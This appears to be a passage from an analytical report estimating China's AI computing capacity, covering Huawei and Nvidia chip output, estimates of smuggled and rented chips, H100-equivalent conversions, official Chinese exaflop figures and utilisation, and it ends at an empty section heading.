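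The gap between Nvidia and Huawei depends partly on how one rates the chips. Somala and Bye also put the Ascend 950 at half an H100, so a B300, at seven times the Ascend 950, is worth 3.5 H100 equivalents (H100e). Cottier and Bye use about 2.5. With that figure, and if Nvidia sold only B300s, the gap would be 20 times and Huawei's share 5%. The two B300 figures may differ because they use different number formats.

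Chip counts would also overstate the growth in Huawei's compute. Its output would nearly double, from about 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million. But the Ascend 950 is rated at about 0.5 H100e, against 0.76 for the 910C, so 1.5 million 950s would provide only about 40% more compute than Huawei made in 2025. The true increase should be somewhat larger, because Huawei was still selling 910Cs early in the year.

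Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is not the same as comparing China with the United States, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and both countries have other chip companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei is likely to make all year.

One of two bottlenecks holding Huawei back is manufacturing. Its partner SMIC can't fit as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can, because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei can compensate with larger chips, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of chips work at one size and defects fall at random, only about 49% will work at twice the size, because both halves must be free of defects. A silicon wafer also holds half as many of the larger chips. Even if each does twice the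 work, the wafer yields 30% less computing power than it would with the smaller ones.

The other bottleneck is memory. An AI chip needs both working dies and high-bandwidth memory, so the scarcer of the two limits output. If Huawei had enough dies for 2 million chips but enough memory for 1 million, it could finish only 1 million, even if SMIC's yield improved. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. A forecast of Chinese compute based only on how many dies SMIC can make could therefore be several times too high.

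## Chips the records miss: smuggling and foreign cloud services

Sales and customs records miss many of the chips that Chinese companies use. The central estimates are 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 and about 1 million H100e rented abroad. Together these exceed the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies owned from recorded sources, so errors in either estimate could greatly change the total.

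### From reported cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of smuggling, one of the chips diverted from the legal supply chain and one of the chips resold to buyers in China. The two should roughly match, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

The diversion estimate starts from 12 cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the estimate treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled.

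Epoch AI then discounts the cases and scales them up:

smuggled chips = chips in reported cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The discounts reduce the 282,000 H100e to about 153,000, based on the middle of each range. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, so the model uses a range of $1.25–2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, the range is zero to 50,000 chips, because the missing chips could be anywhere. A further discount, with a median of 80%, allows for inaccurate reports.

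The detection rate has a median of about 25%, and dividing the 153,000 reported H100 equivalents by that rate gives about 610,000. The full Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

| Detection rate | Chips represented by each reported chip | Total from 153,000 H100e of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 4 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 255,000 |
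| 80% | 1.25 | 190,000 |

Changing the detection rate alone moves the total across nearly the whole published interval, so better evidence about individual cases would barely narrow the estimate.

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling authorities detect. Epoch AI instead relies on an analogy, borrowing rates from research on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It sensibly argues that catching one repeat smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments, whereas a drug seizure reveals only the drugs in that shipment.

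The study also gives two different ranges for the rate, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote. The model probably used the footnote's range. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such inputs, its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. That is 24.5% for 10–60%, which matches the median in the footnote, and 28% for 10–80%. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate.

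Using a single detection rate for all cases may be a bigger problem. Investigators probably find a $2.5 billion scheme more easily than a suitcase of chips. If they detected 60% of smuggling on the scale of the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases but only 10% of the rest, the estimate from the same cases would be about 455,000 H100e instead of 610,000.

Other counts of known cases have the same weakness. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents and trade data. It concludes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. That is very likely right, but an analyst still can't tell whether to multiply the count by two or by ten.

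### Counting the sellers

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with a middle value of about 75. It assumes each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a middle value of about 1,600. Multiplying the middle values gives 120,000 chips. Because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI also assumes that sellers handle only about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to roughly 145,000. The full model gives a somewhat higher number because a few very large sellers push the average volume per seller above the middle value.

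The seller counts come from journalists. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Some shops may have advertised chips they didn't have. Brokers may also sell to each other, so adding up their sales could count the same chip more than once.

Epoch AI also had to decide whether sellers' volumes rise and fall together in its model. If each seller's volume varied independently, high and low draws would mostly cancel out and make the range too narrow, while giving every seller the same volume would make it too wide. So Epoch AI combined one random shock for the whole market with separate variation for each seller. The median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

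The final estimate averages random draws from the two methods, with more weight on diversion. Its median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long upper tail. Suppose each of two estimates is equally likely to be 100,000, 200,000 or 900,000 chips. Both have a median of 200,000, but the average of one draw from each has a median of 500,000, because one high draw pulls the average up.

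Averaging also narrows the 90% interval to 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be reasonable if the two methods' errors were independent and tended to cancel out. But the methods rely partly on the same news reports, and some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. An analyst who thought either method could simply be wrong might instead pick one at random in each run. With the published medians and intervals, that gives a range of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million and a median near 600,000.

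### How independent are the other estimates?

Two earlier estimates are often cited as support. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds an estimate for 2025.

| Median, in H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
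|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | about 660,000 |

The three estimates are much less independent than they look. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers and their sales in 2024 from CNAS too. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used the Supermicro case and a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of chips in about three months. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case came out. The people who produced the other two estimates also gave Epoch AI feedback on its study.

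ChinaTalk seems to have made two mistakes in using the CNAS figure. It counted 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older, slower A100s. Using Epoch AI's conversion would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk also added the low ends of its two yearly ranges, and then the high ends, to get a 90% interval of 193,500 to 1,345,000. That interval is too wide unless the errors in the two years always go in the same direction.

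Much of the remaining difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e), because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest models in 2025.

In a separate check that used none of these cases, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces in December 2024 and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. This is the right order of magnitude, but it measures what was on sale at one date rather than what arrived during the year. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

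A more recent figure is considerably higher. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. How much computing speed that represents depends on the chip model. If all were H100s and each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. If all were B200s at 2 kilowatts and 2.5 H100e each, the total would be about 1.9 million H100e, above the top of Epoch AI's interval. But the figure appeared in late 2026 and may include a year of shipments that Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover.

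### The trade gap with Malaysia

Trade data offer a check that doesn't require guessing what share of smuggling is detected. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded importing $3.2 billion more in servers from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded exporting to China, a gap that Epoch AI describes as consistent with smuggling. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so a Chinese importer has less reason to hide a shipment than a Malaysian exporter does.

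The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e, just over a quarter of the median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because the 660,000 may already include these chips.

There are also innocent explanations for at least part of the gap:

- **Different definitions of the partner country.** Customs offices generally record an import by where the goods were made, and an export by its last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia ships a server to Singapore and a trader there sells it to China, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia does make servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that Wiwynn assembles server racks in the state of Johor, and that Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks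 a month.
- **Different product codes.** Nvidia puts servers under one code and graphics cards under another, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. If Malaysian exporters declare the goods as computer parts and Chinese importers declare them as servers, a gap appears in both categories.
- **Legal goods.** The broad customs codes also cover ordinary computers and servers with permitted AI chips, such as the H20, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until April 2025. The H20 cost about $82,000 per H100e, because it is slow for its price by this measure, so $3.2 billion worth would provide only about 39,000 H100e.
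- **Timing and freight.** Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and import values usually include freight and insurance. These effects normally explain differences of a few per cent, whereas China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's.

The first explanation is the easiest to test. If servers went through Singapore or Hong Kong, Malaysia's recorded exports to those places should be large enough to account for the gap. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out smuggling, because smugglers can use the same route.

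The gap could be larger or smaller than the amount smuggled through Malaysia. CNAS reports that some smugglers label chips as tea or toys, in which case neither country would record a server. A rise in shipments to Malaysia is even weaker evidence of smuggling. When Taiwan's exports of computer equipment to Malaysia surged in early 2025, buyers could have been stocking up before new American rules or processing the goods for sale elsewhere.

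### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they used remotely, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). This was generally legal until November 2026. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was still studying how such rentals worked.

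ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100e through foreign cloud services, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It started with a list of data centres abroad that are known or believed to serve Chinese customers, and gave each site a range. The largest uncertainty is about a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk then added ranges for ordinary cloud rentals in America, Europe and Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for unreported sites. Like the detection rate in smuggling estimates, that multiplier is based on very little data.

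King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set outer limits instead. The lower figure, 670,000 H100e, adds up the rentals that journalists have reported. The upper figure, 9 million, is the world's entire supply of rentable AI compute:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Major designers' AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | about 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips | about 16 million |
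| Remove what the leading American AI developers use | about 11 million |
| Adjust for smaller buyers | about 9 million |

The true number can't be close to 9 million, because banks, drug companies and thousands of start-ups also rent chips. King thinks it is probably around 670,000, or about 7% of the rentable supply, if the news reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median would be about 11%. The two estimates are close, but they only weakly confirm each other because both rely heavily on public reports of Chinese rentals.

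One percentage point of the rentable supply is 90,000 H100e, more than Huawei's entire Horinger campus. The cloud companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing the share of their capacity that serves Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers for this share, and none would give it. King knows of no provider that reports it to the US government either. Cloud companies at least know whom they bill, whereas no single company or official has full figures on smuggling. But a bill to a Singaporean subsidiary may not reveal the Chinese parent.

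The missing data probably also distort estimates of where Chinese companies rent chips. The Carnegie Endowment believes that they rent some inside the United States too, but finds much less information about those rentals. It suggests that the companies prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. An estimate based mainly on reports from Southeast Asia could therefore be roughly right about that region and still miss rentals in some American data centres.

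Analysts disagree somewhat about how useful this compute is. ChinaTalk argues that delays in sending data between China and the data centres probably prevent large-scale training. This is hard to reconcile with Carnegie's account of Alibaba and ByteDance. Training needs very fast connections between the chips, but the chips can all be in one building in Johor while the engineers are in Beijing. Restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

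Any figure for rented compute also goes out of date quickly. In October 2026, IFP put rented compute at about 1 million H100 equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. IFP made that forecast before the United States changed the rules.

### One data centre, three national totals

Suppose Oracle owns 200,000 H100e in Malaysia and rents all of it to ByteDance, and an Emirati company owns 300,000 H100e in Abu Dhabi and rents all of it to OpenAI. The numbers are invented, but both kinds of arrangement exist or are under construction. The table shows how much these two sites would add to each country's total.

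| Counted by | United States | China | Malaysia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Owner | 200,000 | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |
| User | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 500,000, so every method is consistent on its own. But an analyst who combined Malaysia's total by location, America's by owner and China's by user would count the Oracle chips three times. This is easy to do by accident, because the best available source for each country may use a different method.

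Five American companies owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with about 1 million for Chinese companies, a ratio of about 14:1. If Chinese developers rented 1 million H100e from those American companies, counting chips by user instead of owner would change the totals to 13 million and 2 million, and the ratio would fall to 6.5:1. Adding the rented chips to China's total without subtracting them from America's would give 7:1.

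A large Gulf data centre could make the United States look weaker than it is, the opposite of the effect of Oracle's site in Malaysia. A count by location or owner credits the Abu Dhabi chips to the Emirates, although an American company controls their use.

Even "owner" and "user" need definitions. In guidance from January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, noted that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own its computing equipment, manage its digital security and use it. A count by owner should assign chips to whoever owns the computing equipment, even if someone else owns the data centre.

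Assigning chips to countries by user is difficult because the same chip can have more than one user. If OpenAI uses the Abu Dhabi site to answer questions from people in India, the user could be American or Indian. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that a similar choice, whether to count Microsoft or OpenAI as the user when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, changes some developers' totals by around 10–25%. Both companies are American, so that choice doesn't affect the national total. It would affect national totals in the case of Alibaba, which has its own data centres in Malaysia and can rent them to customers from anywhere.

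Estimates of smuggled and rented chips can count the same chips twice, as the case of Megaspeed shows. If an analyst counted all 136,000 of its chips as compute that Chinese customers rent abroad, and also counted the missing 50,000 as smuggled into China, the total would be 186,000, or 50,000 more than the company imported.

### The rules of November 2026

The United States now regulates remote access based on who uses the chips, regardless of where the data centre is. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing capacity to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

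The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s per data centre or group of linked data centres. Nearly all the large clusters in the estimates above would exceed it. A hundred unconnected data centres could still rent out 700 H100e each, or 70,000 in total, without reaching the limit.

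Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Estimates from early or mid-2026 may therefore soon be out of date. But the compute won't necessarily disappear from China's total by user. Some operators may get licences, and Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. A company like ByteDance could need a lot of compute for such systems, and an outsider can't tell from a building's size or power supply whether its chips are used to recommend videos or train a language model.

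The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and restores earlier licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states. Shipments to American companies in the five newly listed countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. These reports and the licence applications could give officials much better data on where the chips are, who owns them and how they are used. Outsiders will benefit only if the government publishes totals. The BIS (2026) announcement contains no estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent.

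Congress is considering measures that could produce more public information. A bill introduced in August 2026 would require an annual assessment of China's AI capabilities, including its computing capacity and its evasion of export controls, with an unclassified version, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* supports making cloud companies verify their customers and report them to the government. Those reports would replace the weakest input in the rental estimates, the multiplier for unknown sites, with records. They would improve smuggling estimates much less, because the detection rate would still be a guess.

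## Turning unlike chips into one number

Estimates of the chips that countries bought, smuggled or rented all use H100-equivalents (H100e), which are a chip's rated speed divided by the H100's in the same number format. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both use 8-bit speeds. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. ChinaTalk's totals imply the following values for three chips common in China.

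| Chip | 8-bit speed, in trillions of operations a second | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | about 296 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 670 | 0.34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,520 | 0.77 |

Sources differ slightly on the speeds. *昇腾 910C*, an online specification sheet, gives Huawei's claim of 1,600 trillion operations per second for the 910C, which would make it equal to 0.81 H100e. Using that figure for the roughly 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count adds only about 26,000 H100e. It is easy to make a larger error with Nvidia's brochures, which also list speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, where the chip skips half of the numbers. Dividing Huawei's ordinary speed by Nvidia's sparse speed would halve the H100e value of every Huawei chip.

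### When the number format changes the answer

Number formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, so AI developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits, according to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*. On many chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. For example, the H20 and the H100 both double in speed from 16-bit to 8-bit, so the H20 is worth 0.15 H100e in either format.

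The 910C can process 8-bit integers but not 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of values and which many recent models use. Engineers can convert these models to 8-bit integers, which may reduce accuracy, or run them in 16-bit. At Huawei's claimed 16-bit speed of 800 trillion operations per second, a 910C doing work that an H100 does in 8-bit counts as only 0.40 H100e.

4-bit speeds are harder to compare, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode. Epoch AI gives the 4-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 950PR as 2,000 trillion operations a second. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed would count the chip as one full H100, whereas Somala and Bye count the Ascend 950 as half of one.

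Somala and Bye put the gap between the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300 at sevenfold, which doesn't match the usual value of 2.5 H100e for a B300. The 4-bit format probably explains this mismatch too. The B300 does about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, seven times as many as the 950PR. In 8-bit, the B300 is worth 2.5 H100e and the 950PR 0.5, so the gap is only fivefold.

### Memory, links, software and repairs

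A chip's rated speed is the number of calculations it could do per second if data always arrived on time, but data often arrives late when the chip is running a language model.

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory. It can read them once for all the users it is serving, but it must do the calculations separately for each user. So the chip's speed depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory, when it serves few users, and on how fast it can calculate when it serves many.

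The H20 has 15% of the H100's rated speed, but it reads 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, compared with the H100's 3.35 trillion. When serving a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them all in about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21.

| Users served at once | H100, tokens a second | H20, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 380 | about 460 |
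| 256 | about 12,200 | about 2,100 |

The H20 is about 20% faster with 8 users, but the H100 is nearly six times as fast with 256. This calculation leaves out the memory each conversation needs. Once the model is loaded, the H100 has 10 of its 80 gigabytes free, and the H20 has 26 of its 96. If each conversation took half a gigabyte, the H100 could serve 20 users at once and the H20 could serve 52, so the H20 would produce about twice as many tokens in total. In practice, operators usually spread a model over several chips, which eases the memory shortage.

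ChinaTalk can therefore argue that the H20 is more powerful than the H100 for serving models, while The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* calls it "not very good for much". Training a model, or reading a long document before answering, takes a lot of calculation for each byte read from memory, and counting an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 is about right for that work.

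Tests on another pair of AI cards show a similar pattern. One was rated at 17.9% of the other's speed but reached 36.9% in use, according to TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*. The gap was 7% with 8 users and 64% with 256. The article credits software for the slower card's good showing, but relatively fast memory could also explain it, since the gap would then be expected to grow this much with the number of users.

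A large model runs on many chips that have to exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters. If a chip calculates for 8 milliseconds and then waits 2 milliseconds for data, halving the link speed lengthens each step from 10 milliseconds to 12. The chip then does 17% less work in the same time, but its H100e value stays the same. Blablová and Rahman put the bandwidth of Huawei's newer links at less than half of Nvidia's.

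Huawei compensates with larger groups of chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910Cs, while Nvidia's GB200 rack has 72 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. CloudMatrix is roughly 1.7 times as fast, but it uses 5.3 times as many chips and about four times the power, so Nvidia's rack gets 2.3 times as much performance from each watt. Huawei's planned systems will link 8,192 chips, but Somala and Bye explain that chips far apart will have less bandwidth between them than neighbours do.

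Programmers can reach only as much of a chip's rated speed as its software allows. Researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that the 910C delivered 60% of the H100's performance in inference (running a trained model), according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. That result is about a fifth below the chip's rating of 0.77, but it beat expectations, and hand-written code could improve it.

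This software gap may be closing. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that common machine-learning software supported Huawei's links less well than Nvidia's. By October 2026, Shan and Patel, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, described Huawei's software as "already mature and well developed", after DeepSeek released versions of several of its own tools for Huawei chips. A fixed discount for Chinese software would soon be out of date.

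Reliability is the hardest factor to quantify. If a chip breaks down once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a breakdown about every four and a half hours. Each one may force a training run to restart from its last saved copy. Breakdowns may be a bigger problem with smuggled chips, because Nvidia won't service them. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how easily other engineers can repair them.

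### A measure for inference

Epoch AI published an alternative in November 2026. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) compares chips for inference by their memory and the communication between them as well as their speed, because inference performance can improve much more than raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The difference is large for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An average H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

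An agent keeps returning to the same long record of what it has read and done. SemiAnalysis explains that storing this record puts pressure on the chip's fast memory, and operators have to move parts of it between chips or into slower memory. In one test in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, Nvidia's H200 was competitive with the newer B200 per dollar with few users, but fell behind with many because it had too little fast memory. The H100 has even less memory than the H200, yet both count as 1 H100e.

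Most chips used in China would compare better if chips were judged on memory alone. The table shows each chip's memory bandwidth and memory size divided by the H100's.

| Chip | Rated speed, H100e | Memory bandwidth, H100 = 1 | Memory size, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Huawei 910C | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| Huawei 950PR | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Huawei 950DT | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
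| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The two versions of the Ascend 950, the 950PR and the 950DT, use the same silicon for calculation, so they have the same value in H100e. But the 950DT, which Huawei planned to release in the last quarter of 2026, can read its memory 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR. The 950PR is meant for processing prompts, where calculation matters more than memory speed.

The H20 shows how much this could change a national total. China bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as 224,000 H100e. If each were worth a full H100 for serving models, Chinese companies would own about 2.3 million H100e instead of 1 million. The ratio of American-owned to Chinese-owned compute would fall from 14:1 to about 6:1.

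Slow links and the lack of Nvidia's newest systems would instead widen the American lead. If an H100e did the same amount of agentic work in both countries a year ago, and American companies got all of the 1.8-fold improvement since then, the ratio would rise from 14 to 1 to about 25 to 1. Both calculations are deliberately extreme. Li's growth figures are for the whole world, so they can't show which effect is larger, and I would not assume that an inference measure makes China look better or worse overall.

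Electricity can be as important as the number of chips. Artificial Analysis tests how many coding agents a system can serve at acceptable speed for each megawatt it uses. This measure makes sense for a company that can't get more power, but less so for one with cheap power and too few chips, which is closer to Huawei's position. Artificial Analysis developed the test with Nvidia, according to Forkast, and Nvidia benefits if buyers judge systems by their energy efficiency.

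### China's official exaflops

The Chinese government publishes its own total for what it calls intelligent computing power, meaning capacity suited to AI. The total reached 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to a National Data Administration report described in *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. An exaflop is a million trillion operations a second. CCPIT doesn't give the number format for those operations, and the conversion to H100e depends on it.

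| Assumed format | H100's speed, in trillions of operations a second | 1,590 exaflops in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1.6 million |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 24 million |

The 32-bit reading is implausible, because the world's major chip designers had sold only about 20 million H100e by then. The 16-bit reading is the more likely of the other two. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, a short online notice, labels the administration's figure for July 2026 as 16-bit. This is weak evidence, and it applies to the 2025 figure only if the administration used the same format in both years.

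An older Chinese government plan shows why the number format matters. It aimed for more than 300 exaflops of total computing power by 2025, 35% of it "intelligent" computing, according to a translation by CSET. That is about 105 exaflops, so the reported 1,590 would be 15 times the goal. China's capacity did grow quickly, but if the plan counted in 32-bit and the later figure in 16-bit, much of that gap comes from the change of units. The H100's rating is almost 15 times higher in 16-bit than in 32-bit.

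Two government bodies publish such totals, and the table converts them all as if they were in 16-bit.

| Date | Exaflops | Published by | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry | 0.8 million |
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | 1.6 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry | 1.9 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration | 2.5 million |

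The June 2025 figure comes from *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025), and the March 2026 figure from *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026).

A doubling in the second half of 2025 looks suspicious, since 0.8 million H100e is one and a half times what Huawei made in the whole year. The ministry's own figures also grew 2.4-fold in nine months, so a switch from one government body to the other isn't the main reason for the doubling. The ministry's growth works out to about 3.2-fold a year, nearly as fast as the world's total stock, but in Epoch AI's data China's share of the world total is falling. Some of the official growth could come from officials finding and counting more existing data centres.

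Still, 1.6 million H100e is close to independent estimates. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million H100e: 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made by Chinese designers. If official surveys miss the smuggled chips, the comparable figure is about 1.4 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the case for the 16-bit reading is that it gives a believable total. The comparison also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which an official count of domestic capacity presumably leaves out.

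### Installed is not the same as working

A national total in H100e measures what the chips could do at full speed. The work they actually do depends on three further shares:

working compute = installed H100e × share in service × share of time in use × share of rated speed reached

Suppose a country has 1 million H100e, of which 90% are in service. Those in service are used half the time and reach 40% of their rated speed while working. The result is 180,000 H100e of working compute. People use "utilisation" for both the 50% and the 40%, so two published utilisation rates may not be comparable.

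In China, use of computing capacity seems to be very uneven. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, found large differences in how heavily operators load their AI computing centres. It singled out centres led by local governments or state-owned investors as needing to become more useful. Hohhot, the city in Inner Mongolia whose computing hub includes Horinger, also still has to improve its use of computing capacity, according to an article by 郑行昱 and 牟雯波 on the national statistics bureau's website.

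Some of these centres are also too small for the most demanding work. According to the academy, training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, with capacity measured in exaflops. Centres with a few hundred petaflops can run models or train smaller ones. At 16-bit precision, 100 petaflops is about 100 H100e, so a hundred 100-petaflop centres would add 10,000 H100e to China's total without giving any developer a 10,000-chip cluster.

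China's government is trying to connect idle capacity with customers through a national platform. At the end of 2025, the platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could assign work to 110,000 petaflops, about 7% of the official total. This share is not a utilisation rate, because Alibaba can fill its own data centres without the platform.

The evidence for the United States is more indirect, but it suggests heavy use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. American companies own most of that capacity and are unlikely to leave working chips idle during a shortage. But the finding compares global growth rates and doesn't measure how heavily American chips are used.

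American chips are more likely to be idle because they have no power yet. A company can receive chips months before its building has a grid connection. If 15% of American chips were waiting for power and every Chinese chip were running, a ratio of 14 to 1 would fall to about 12 to 1.

Idle Chinese centres could easily outweigh that. Suppose 40% of China's compute is in local-government centres that are busy 20% of the time, and everything else in both countries is busy 60% of the time. China's average is then 44%, and the 14 to 1 ratio becomes 19 to 1, or about 16 to 1 after allowing for the American chips without power. These rates are invented, but they show that the adjustment is modest unless idleness is extreme. Idleness also matters less when comparing leading developers, since an underused city-run centre doesn't slow down ByteDance. Utilisation matters more when estimating a country's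 chips from the tokens it produces, as in ChinaTalk's second estimate.

Most totals, including ChinaTalk's, still include chips that have failed or been retired. Worldwide this has little effect, because the stock grows 3.3-fold a year and only about 9% of it is more than two years old. China's stock is older. The Nvidia A100s, A800s and H800s it bought legally before late 2023 amount to about 217,000 H100e, over a fifth of what Chinese companies owned from recorded sales at the end of 2025. Even so, if a quarter of the chips that old had stopped working in both countries, the ratio would rise only from 14 to 1 to about 14.5 to 1.

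### Why the Top500 is a poor guide

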